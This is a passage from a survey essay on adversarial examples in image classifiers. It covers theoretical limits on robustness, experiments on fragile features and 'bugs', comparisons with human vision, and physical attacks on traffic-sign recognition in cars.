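(This formula includes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' correction of a misprint in the original exponent.) If the pictures are uniform random noise, so that U = 1, the formula gives more than 99% at ε = 1. A distance of 1 is short in a cube whose longest diagonal, for CIFAR-10 pictures, is about 55.

Photographs are nothing like static, and the guarantee vanishes quickly as U grows. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, it is gone once U reaches 7, which happens if a class fills less than a seventh of the cube. A class whose pictures only avoid the brightest tenth of the range in every value fills 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, so the formula guarantees nothing even at a budget of 10, twenty times the standard. A classifier could still be easy to fool on such a class for other reasons.

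For the L-infinity budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even for images of static. Shafahi and colleagues found shapes in the cube that nearly match their bound under this norm, so no proof could improve the bound much in general.

Shafahi and colleagues also questioned the common belief that more pixels make a task fundamentally harder to defend. They proved that replacing each pixel of the standard handwritten digits with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier by exactly b. The L2 length of the pictures grows by the same factor, so the change needed stays the same relative to the picture. Normally trained networks were nevertheless easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attributed to the training.

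Shafahi and colleagues also compared networks for classifying images of digits, enlarged to 3,136 values each, with networks for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suspect this is because images within each CIFAR-10 class vary more.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" ends by calling its title question "ill-posed". Every classification task has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, but the limit depends on the data, the norm used to measure changes to an image, and how large a change the attacker can make. Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images. A classifier can also escape the paper's theorems by answering "don't know" for most of the cube of possible images, although an attacker could then alter pictures so that it declines to answer.

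### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras and colleagues (2018) proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict. As Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin summarise the result, any accurate classifier for a particular two-class data distribution must be vulnerable to small L-infinity changes.

For an example of such data, suppose that one value in each picture is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, with +1 standing for "dog" and −1 for "cat". The other 3,071 values are weaker evidence, each averaging +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up the weak values is right 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who may change each value by 0.1 can turn the +0.05 averages into −0.05 and vice versa, which cuts accuracy to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

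No classifier can be highly accurate both on ordinary pictures and under attack. After the attack, a dog's weak values look exactly like an ordinary cat's. To get the attacked dog right, a classifier has to ignore those values and rely on the strong one, so it will also misclassify ordinary cats whose strong value points to "dog". The strong value points to "dog" in 95% of dogs and 5% of cats, a ratio of 19. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19 times the error rate on ordinary pictures, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary pictures has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

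The proof is sound, but it raises the problem of the true boundary again. In this artificial world, a picture with the strong value of a dog and the weak values of a cat is almost certainly a cat, so a classifier that labels the attacked dog "cat" is giving the answer the evidence supports. Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse most of the evidence about what the picture shows. With a budget of 0.01 per value, the weak values would still average +0.04 for dogs, and the more accurate classifier would also be the more robust one.

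### Two networks that differ only slightly

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) discusses how little a perfect score proves about stability. Its main theorem uses specially constructed data.

The dogs are the 2ⁿ corners of a small cube centred at zero, all equally likely. The corners lie on the sphere of radius 1, so each of their coordinates is either 1/√n or −1/√n. The cats lie on the same sphere, but outside a slightly larger cube whose sides are 1 + ε times as long, which leaves a gap between the classes. Half of the pictures are dogs and half are cats.

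One network labels a point "dog" if every coordinate lies between −1/√n and 1/√n. A second network widens these limits to ±(1 + ε/2)/√n. Both label all the training and test data correctly, however much data there is. But every dog lies exactly on the first network's boundary, at a corner of the cube these limits define. After a tiny change, a dog stays inside that cube only if all n coordinates move inwards or stay put. A random change does this with probability 1/2ⁿ, so in ten dimensions, 99.9% of tiny random changes make the first network label the dog "cat". The second network's labels stay correct under every change smaller than half the width of the gap that the construction guarantees.

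The two networks have the same weights and differ only in their biases. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the hidden layer by a small number changes no labels and can make the difference between the networks as small as one likes. A training method that uses only errors on the data therefore can't distinguish the stable network from the unstable one, even if it also forces the weights to stay small.

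The stable network can also fail. Bastounis and colleagues moved k of the 2ⁿ corners outwards until they lay exactly on the network's boundary. Each new picture has a probability of k/2ⁿ⁺¹ of being one of these corners. A developer might certify the network on every training and test picture and still meet one of them later. The researchers conclude that, to minimise this risk, a developer would need to certify a set of pictures that grows exponentially with n.

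With a single bad corner and ten dimensions, one picture in 2,048 is bad. By the 3/N rule, a developer would need to certify about 6,100 pictures to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. That number rises to 6.3 million with 20 dimensions and to more than 10⁹²⁵ with 3,072 dimensions.

These numbers are alarming mainly because the failure is so rare. If one picture in 1,000 were bad, a set of about 3,000 certified pictures would probably include a bad one, regardless of the number of dimensions. Bastounis and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that a certificate remains valid for future samples, which is true of any particular future picture. But if the developer certifies the network on random pictures that weren't used in training, the 3/N rule still limits what fraction of new pictures from the same source would fail the same check. That limit doesn't apply to an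 attacker, who can choose the bad corner.

The construction also differs from real image classifiers in important ways. It places half of the data exactly on a decision boundary, and nobody has shown that photographs lie on the boundaries of trained networks. Adding a little random noise to the dogs would reveal the instability at once, whereas the networks that Sutton and colleagues tested withstood noise much better than attacks. The loss in the theorem depends only on the final labels, while ordinary training also rewards a network for giving the correct class a bigger lead over the others. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could remove this kind of instability, although checking every point around each picture may take too much computing when n is large.

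Another theorem in the survey by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin shows that, for a given number of layers and neurons, there are data with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is unstable. A larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same data.

### Classes that are small and far apart

Suppose that every possible picture of a dog is at least 2ε away from every possible picture of anything else, and the same holds for every other class. Then a robust classifier exists: it gives each input the label of the closest possible picture. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog by less than ε, the closest possible picture is still of a dog.

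Pal and colleagues (2023) worked out more general conditions of this kind, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate. A class is localized if nearly all of its pictures fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows, so that the volume is at most

C · e^(−an)

for some constants C and a. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, at a rate that depends on the attacker's budget. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

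Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localized. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, with the generator as the class. For each class they fitted a box around the pictures, aligned with the directions in which they vary, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. A λ of 0.80 at 32 × 32 corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, compared with 1 for the whole cube.

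If the densities are as high as these boxes imply, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples for 32 × 32 images only if the attacker can change each pixel value by about half of its range, which is enough to turn any photograph plain grey.

The estimate probably understates how varied the true classes are. Fitting a box in so many dimensions takes tens of thousands of pictures per class, but the researchers had only 300 for each kind of seed and 500 for each kind of food. They made the rest by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing these. Still, λ would have to be nearly 300 times smaller than the smallest value they measured for a class before the formula gave any guarantee, even at the largest distortion in the table below.

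Images therefore seem to meet the condition that a robust classifier requires. It is unknown whether the classes are also far enough apart, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check for real images. The theorems on both sides do not yet settle whether blind spots are avoidable for photographs.

Attacks still got easier as the pictures got larger. The researchers shrank the same pictures to four sizes. For each collection and size, they trained 16 networks, combining four designs with four kinds of training or defence. The table shows the typical change per value (the root mean square, in steps out of 255) enough to fool the most robust of the 16 on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly.

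| Picture size | Vegetable seeds | Food | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 128 × 128 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 256 × 256 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 400 × 400 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The researchers don't claim to know the cause, which could be the way image classes are arranged in space or the design of the networks. The theorem about enlarged digits shows that a trend like this can come from training alone, though a large photograph also contains detail that an enlarged digit doesn't.

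They also proved a theorem about attackers who want a particular wrong label. If each label covers at least a share V of the cube, aiming for a chosen label adds an L2 distance of only about √(ln(1/V)/π), regardless of image size. For ten labels with equal shares, that is 0.86. But the theorem assumes the same limit on density as Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, so it has the same difficulty with real images.

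A simpler argument that robust classifiers exist doesn't require measuring any volumes. If people correctly label every picture within some budget, then human judgement is a classifier that is robust to that budget. Any remaining impossibility would have to concern networks or how we train them. But people sometimes mislabel such pictures, as the judges in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues did.

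### Finding a robust classifier

A robust classifier may exist without any practical way to find it. For example, nobody can apply the rule of choosing the closest possible picture, because nobody has a list of all possible pictures. A developer could use the closest training picture instead, but this can fail badly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes such a failure with the two concentric spheres. When the radii are 1 and 1.3, two random points on the outer sphere are usually about 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a typical point on the inner one. The closest training point to a point on the outer sphere is therefore usually of the wrong class. The paper's own method, which links points within a chosen distance of each other, does produce a robust classifier for the spheres.

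Gilmer and colleagues found that training can move a network away from a perfect solution. They set the coefficients of their squaring network to correct values and then continued training. The average loss fell, but the loss on the worst inputs rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find adversarial examples again. Ordinary training rewards more confident answers on average, and a network can become more confident on average while getting a few very rare points wrong.

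Boche and colleagues proved more generally that no single learning algorithm can recover every network with real-number weights from examples of its behaviour, even though each of those networks exists and can be run on a computer. This limit is unlikely to cause blind spots in practice, because it can be avoided by accepting a small inaccuracy or using rounded numbers, as real computers do.

Computing time may be a more serious obstacle. Bubeck and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that a simple linear classifier solves accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a fairly small number of examples contains enough information to find one. But they proved that no efficient algorithm can find one if it uses the data only through averages, as many standard training methods do. These data were also built for the proof, and it isn't known whether photographs pose a similar problem.

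Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, with random weights and no training. They proved that, for a fixed input, a single step along the gradient changes the output class with a probability of at least 95%. The step only needs to be about as long as the input's length divided by √n, times a constant that depends on the network's design. For a picture with values between 0 and 1, that length is typically about 0.5 before multiplying by the constant.

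The core of the proof is short. With high probability, the network's score is no further than some number a from zero, and its gradient has a size of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so moving against it lowers a positive score by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance. Over the whole distance the score falls by at least

(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, and the sign flips. Making this rigorous for a single step takes more work. The theorem needs a fixed number of layers whose widths don't grow too much from one to the next, and a smooth function in place of ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect ReLU networks to behave in the same way. Other researchers had already proved similar results for ReLU networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

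An untrained network's labels are meaningless, so these are adversarial examples only in the sense that the prediction changes. But the result suggests that the fragility of image networks doesn't come from the data alone, because it is present before training. Adversarial training can remove much of that fragility, even though it usually starts from random weights too.

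## Experiments on networks and human observers: what the blind spots consist of

If a network's blind spots are accidents of its particular weights, better training might remove them without making the network less accurate. But if they come from patterns that help the network label ordinary photographs, removing them means losing some of that help. Researchers have tested these explanations by training new networks on altered pictures, and have also compared networks' judgements with people's.

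### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from a picture, such as how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that has been rescaled to have average 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if

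E[y · f(x)] > 0

and it is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A fragile feature ("non-robust" in the paper) meets the first condition but not the second. The artificial dogs and cats from the earlier example of a conflict between accuracy and robustness have both robust and fragile features. One value matches the label 95% of the time, which gives an average of 0.90, and an attacker who can change each value by 0.1 lowers this only to 0.80. The sum of the 3,071 weaker values has a higher average on ordinary pictures, 0.94, but the same attack lowers it to −0.94.

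To find out whether photographs contain fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then gave every training picture a target class and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class. For example, the network might classify an altered picture of a cat as a deer, though a person would still see a cat. The researchers labeled that picture "deer" and trained a new network only on pictures altered and relabeled this way. They then tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

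In one version the target class was random. In the other it depended on the original class, so all the cats became "deer", for example. The researchers also tried both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer and broader classes than ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
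| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every cat in the training set is labelled "deer" and every deer "dog", a network that learns only from the objects shown in the pictures will label every deer in the test "dog" and score zero. The new network got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%. Every training picture labelled "deer" was a photograph of a cat, so the network could only have learned about deer from the alterations. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also appear in ordinary photographs of deer.

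This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since two networks trained on the same kind of photographs are likely to pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. For each one, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal description of it matched that of the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures was somewhat robust. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their network kept 42.2% accuracy under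 attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Filtering the data therefore helps against very small changes but does not replace adversarial training.

### Leaks and bugs

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a weakness in the version with random labels. Because the labels are random, they are at first unrelated to what the pictures visibly show. The attack then pushes every picture slightly towards its target class, which may also alter robust features, such as the overall shape of an animal. A network could learn a robust feature from these faint changes and use it on the test photographs, where the feature is much stronger.

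Goh tested this with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear classifier trained only on these features of the randomly labelled pictures reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with 88%, but that seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak could account for more of the accuracy than he suggests. With fixed labels, the same method gave 6.81%, worse than guessing. The fixed-label version is therefore better evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed it partly to deal with this leak.

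In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that fragile features can't be the whole explanation. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design, then changed the attack to find pictures that fooled the target but that the other ten still labelled correctly. At 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled the target 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its pictures also fooled a freshly trained network. The new attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its pictures fooled the fresh network.

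Nakkiran trained a network on these pictures after shifting each class's label to another class, so that a cat was labelled "deer". On ordinary test photographs, the network gave the correct label 2.5% of the time and the shifted label 75.9% of the time. So it had learned to recognize what the pictures showed and had learned nothing useful from the alterations. He calls such adversarial examples "bugs", meaning faults of one network that don't reflect any pattern in the data.

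He also built a task in which bugs are the only possible explanation. The pictures are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A rule based on average brightness resists changes of up to 0.9 per value. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change the network's answer on almost every test picture. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

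In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that bugs exist. They had claimed only that fragile features cause some adversarial examples, which would remain even if every bug were fixed. That is a reasonable defence, though their paper's title suggests a stronger claim.

How common each kind is depends on the size of the change to the picture. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra networks of the same design as the one they attacked, and measured how much each successful attack changed the extra networks' average output. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the usual difference between pictures of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that are likely bugs, meaning they scored below 0.10.

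| L-infinity budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

At the standard budget, nearly all the attacks on the ordinary network also moved the other networks. The ordinary network may still have had bugs at that budget, since Nakkiran found them at 8/255 in nearly every picture once he searched for them. The table shows what PGD tends to find, and PGD follows the steepest slope, which usually leads towards patterns that all the networks have learned.

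Bugs are also easier to disrupt by altering the picture. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured their attacked pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those made with Nakkiran's method, which the network usually went back to labelling correctly.

The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of likely bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but exploiting patterns shared between networks still took a change of about 3 steps out of 255 per value. Adversarial training raised that to about 13. A developer who removes bugs can therefore leave most of the weakness in place. More photographs of the same kind may not help with the rest, because fragile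 features are real patterns and more data makes them easier to learn.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how close the nearest error should be, given how often a network mislabels noisy pictures. If the decision boundary is flat and a share μ of noisy copies fall on the wrong side, the distance to the boundary is

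d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. This is the formula behind randomized smoothing, used here to predict errors instead of ruling them out.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise typically has an L2 size of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. So a network that mislabels one noisy copy in a hundred should have an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original picture than those copies are. Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times the size of the attack, where a flat boundary would produce hardly any errors.

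Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

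Ordinary networks can therefore have errors so close to ordinary pictures without having a strangely folded boundary. This is compatible with fragile features, because a network's reliance on them can bring even a flat boundary close to a picture. But the prediction isn't reliable for every network. The robust digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained resists small changes but does no better in noise.

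A theorem shows that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where μ is the fraction of noisy copies that are errors and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy can be more than 0.5 from an error only if fewer than about three noisy copies in ten million are errors. Networks make far more errors than that. One that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy pictures with σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

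Testing on noisy images can also expose a false defence. The researchers tested several published ImageNet defences that had turned out to hide the gradient, including random resizing and padding, and none improved accuracy in noise. Methods that did make a classifier more robust to small changes usually improved its accuracy in noise somewhat.

Adversarial training didn't improve accuracy on every kind of altered image. At the most severe reduction in contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate, while an ordinary one was 85.7% accurate. An ImageNet network trained with noise labelled 57% of very noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% after the pictures were compressed as JPEGs. The compression was hard for a person to see, and no attacker had chosen it.

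### Static that a network calls a cat

Blind spots can also occur in images unlike any photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that meant nothing to people but that networks classified with high confidence as particular objects. These "fooling images" aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, since they have no original label to preserve.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of the space of images a network assigns to a class in this way. They considered the set of all images to which the network gives a class, such as "cat", a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they:

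1. filled a picture with random static, each value drawn evenly between 0 and 1;
2. computed the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of "cat" and took a step uphill;
3. set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1;
4. repeated the last two steps until the probability passed 0.9, and kept the result.

They did this up to a million times per class, then estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁ to λₙ are the variances of the samples along n perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), it is

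(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Equal variance in two directions and none in a third gives 2. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because the samples lie nearly on a line.

The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is one in four on a flat surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. When the true dimension is high, even a million samples are too few for this method, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

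For a standard, non-robust CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For photographs of one class, the two figures were about 10 and 20. A standard ImageNet network gave more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, and photographs gave about 20.

CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, gave similar results. Its sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both had participation ratios above 135,000. However, the researchers required a similarity of 0.6 between picture and caption, and natural pictures usually reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption, so the bedroom set leaves out most real photographs of bedrooms.

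Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. In the more robust networks, the sets had lower dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust, and the search had to move further from the static to reach them. Most samples still looked like noise, but for a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, a few were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. The classes these came from had participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80.

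### Does high dimension cause the weakness?

Salvatore and colleagues propose that it does. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of the space, every picture must be close to it, so an attacker can turn anything into a cat. They support this with a model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space with D. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

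(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term falls from 510 for d = 10 to 2 for d = 3,060.

The second term depends on size as well as dimension. A tiny ball with all 3,072 dimensions has a squared distance of 512 from a random picture, the same as a single point. Even for a large ellipsoid with every dimension, the reported squared distance is about 50, which is an L2 distance of about 7, or 14 times the standard budget of 0.5. The model shows how a higher dimension can bring a set closer, but it doesn't explain why a change of 0.5 is enough to fool a network.

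The correlation could arise because robustness lowers the measured dimension, rather than because a lower dimension makes a network robust. The search starts from static, and a million pictures of static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops almost at once and the samples are still nearly static, which gives a figure like 3,060. If the network is robust, the search has to change the picture more, so the samples become less like static and the ratio falls.

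Strictly, the dimension is 3,072 for all of these networks, because confidence changes continuously and a small enough change in any direction leaves an image in the set. The same must be true of people, who still see a cat after someone adds a little static to the photograph. The figures of 10 and 20 describe how photographs vary, and nobody has sampled the full set of images that people would call cats.

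The fixed confidence threshold is another concern. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to CIFAR-10 photographs that they label correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The search therefore requires much more confidence from a robust network than it shows on real photographs. Multiplying all its class scores by a constant would leave every label the same but alter which images pass the threshold, so the measured dimension could change while robust accuracy stayed the same.

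Nakkiran's black and white squares show that classes with the full dimension aren't always vulnerable to small changes. The brightness rule assigns half of the whole space to each class, so both have the full dimension, yet it resists changes of up to 0.9. Random static lies close to the rule's boundary, but the squares don't. Salvatore and colleagues compared the distances to the boundary from photographs and from static in CIFAR-10 networks, and found that the two rose and fell together. Their measure is therefore relevant to real pictures, but this result doesn't show what causes what.

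To test whether changing the dimension changes robustness, a developer could train networks that differ only in a penalty on how widely the images they classify confidently are spread, then attack them with a strong method. None of the 18 networks was trained this way. Until someone runs this test, high dimension may be a cause of blind spots or just another way of observing them.

### Pictures that influence people too

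If some adversarial examples use real patterns in photographs, they might also affect people slightly. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested people on pictures altered to fool several networks at once. They showed each picture for less than a tenth of a second, too briefly for people to move their eyes or look again, and asked them to choose between two classes. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals.

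Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than they would have by chance. This effect is much weaker than the one on networks, because a person can lean towards one of two nearly identical pictures and still label both correctly.

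*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites several studies, including work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in which images designed to control adversarially trained networks also affected human behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on more robust networks are more likely to change what a picture shows. It suggests that robust networks rely more on features that people use, but two systems can share some features and still separate the classes in different places.

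### Sixty people and 1,008 disputed pictures

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested where robust networks and people draw the lines between categories. The researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for images that two of them confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They adjusted the input to an image generator rather than altering photographs, trying 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. The generator kept the results looking like objects, unlike the static in earlier experiments.

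They produced 1,008 pictures using eight classes and every pair of classifiers. Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures online, so each picture received ten judgments. The participants chose between the two labels the classifiers had given and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They could take as long as they wanted.

The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice among the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply too ambiguous. Even when participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

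The near-chance result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks, because the design fixed the average over the four classifiers at 50%. The two classifiers being compared always disagreed, and participants had to choose one of their two labels, so every answer matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have done much better than the others. In simulations of people who saw as one of the classifiers did, that classifier matched about 86% to 88% of the choices. With the real participants, no classifier stood out in this way.

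Seventeen other robust classifiers give better evidence, because the researchers hadn't used them to make the pictures. On average they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with participants more often, although 17 is a small sample for detecting such a trend.

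Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the search was designed to find pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, not people. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with participants.

The result is consistent with the classifiers' scores on RobustBench. Adversarial training uses only images within the perturbation budget around each training photograph, and these pictures weren't limited to that range. A network could reach perfect robust accuracy at 4/255 and still have blind spots on pictures that people find easy.

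### Human vision as proof that a robust classifier is possible

One argument that a robust classifier must be possible is that the human brain, a physical system that learned from a finite amount of experience, usually labels slightly altered photographs correctly. The argument is strongest for the smallest changes. Changes of size 1/255 are hardly visible to a person, but they reduce CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to below 2%.

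Critics can reply that nobody has attacked a human brain the way researchers attack networks, because nobody can read a gradient from a person. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites Kriegeskorte's (2015) suggestion that biological vision may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because individual observers are so hard to target.

In Nakkiran's experiment, the pictures nearly always fooled the network they were made for but hardly ever fooled a new network of the same design. If the new network had been tested only with those pictures, it would have seemed almost immune, though a direct attack would have fooled it easily. People are in the same position when they look at adversarial examples made for a machine. Their resistance shows that they don't share most of the machine's weaknesses, but it is little evidence of whether they have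 their own.

An attack on a person wouldn't necessarily need a gradient. Square Attack, which doesn't use one, fooled one ImageNet network after an average of 197 submissions, and participants in the 2026 study judged about 200 pictures in 20 minutes. But Square Attack needs exact class scores, and a person can report only a choice and a rough level of confidence. People also get tired and remember what they have already seen, so they may not give the same answer to the same picture twice. Such a search could find a weakness, but failing to find one would be poor evidence that the person had none.

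The definition of an adversarial example also favors people over networks in this comparison, because an altered picture that most people classify differently counts as invalid, not as a human error. Researchers can avoid this by judging a hurried observer against people with plenty of time, or one observer against many others. People do make mistakes by those standards, as the experiment with brief glimpses showed.

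Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can resist the attacks that defeat today's networks, at least when the changes are small and the viewer has time to look. It doesn't prove that a classifier can be free of blind spots. It also doesn't show how to build a resistant classifier, since people learn from moving scenes, touch and years of experience, while a network trained on CIFAR-10 learns from 50,000 small still pictures.

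## Observation of deployed systems, and what rules on testing require

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fed digital pictures straight into a network. A product such as a car takes its own pictures while it moves, and other software determines how the product responds to the network's output. To learn whether blind spots matter outside the laboratory, researchers have tested products and looked for attacks by real offenders. Lawmakers and standards bodies have had to decide how much robustness a developer must show.

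### Stickers, spectacles and a toy turtle

In a physical attack, someone alters an object instead of an image file. The change can be visible, because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, the aim is often to mislead an automated system that no person is watching. They mention coin-sized stickers, A4 sheets of paper attached to clothing, and coloured spectacles that fool face recognition. The results still count as adversarial examples if a person would name the object correctly. But the usual norm budgets describe them badly, because the attacker changes a small part of the picture by a large amount.

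Road signs became the standard target. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered signs so that a classifier mistook them for other signs. In a second paper that year, they attacked object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. Such an attack can hide a real sign or make a false one appear. Also in 2018, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a toy turtle that a Google image classifier labelled "rifle" from various angles, as Communications of the ACM reports.

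*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, from 2019, claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving. One vulnerable car doesn't show how common the weakness is, and for several years nobody compared different makes.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues made that comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested. One car could recognise only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

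Wang and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks: the 2018 attack on detectors by Eykholt and colleagues, one from 2019 by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, and one from 2022 by Jia, Lu and colleagues. None of these groups had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Because the team had no access to the cars' software, it computed the patterns on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

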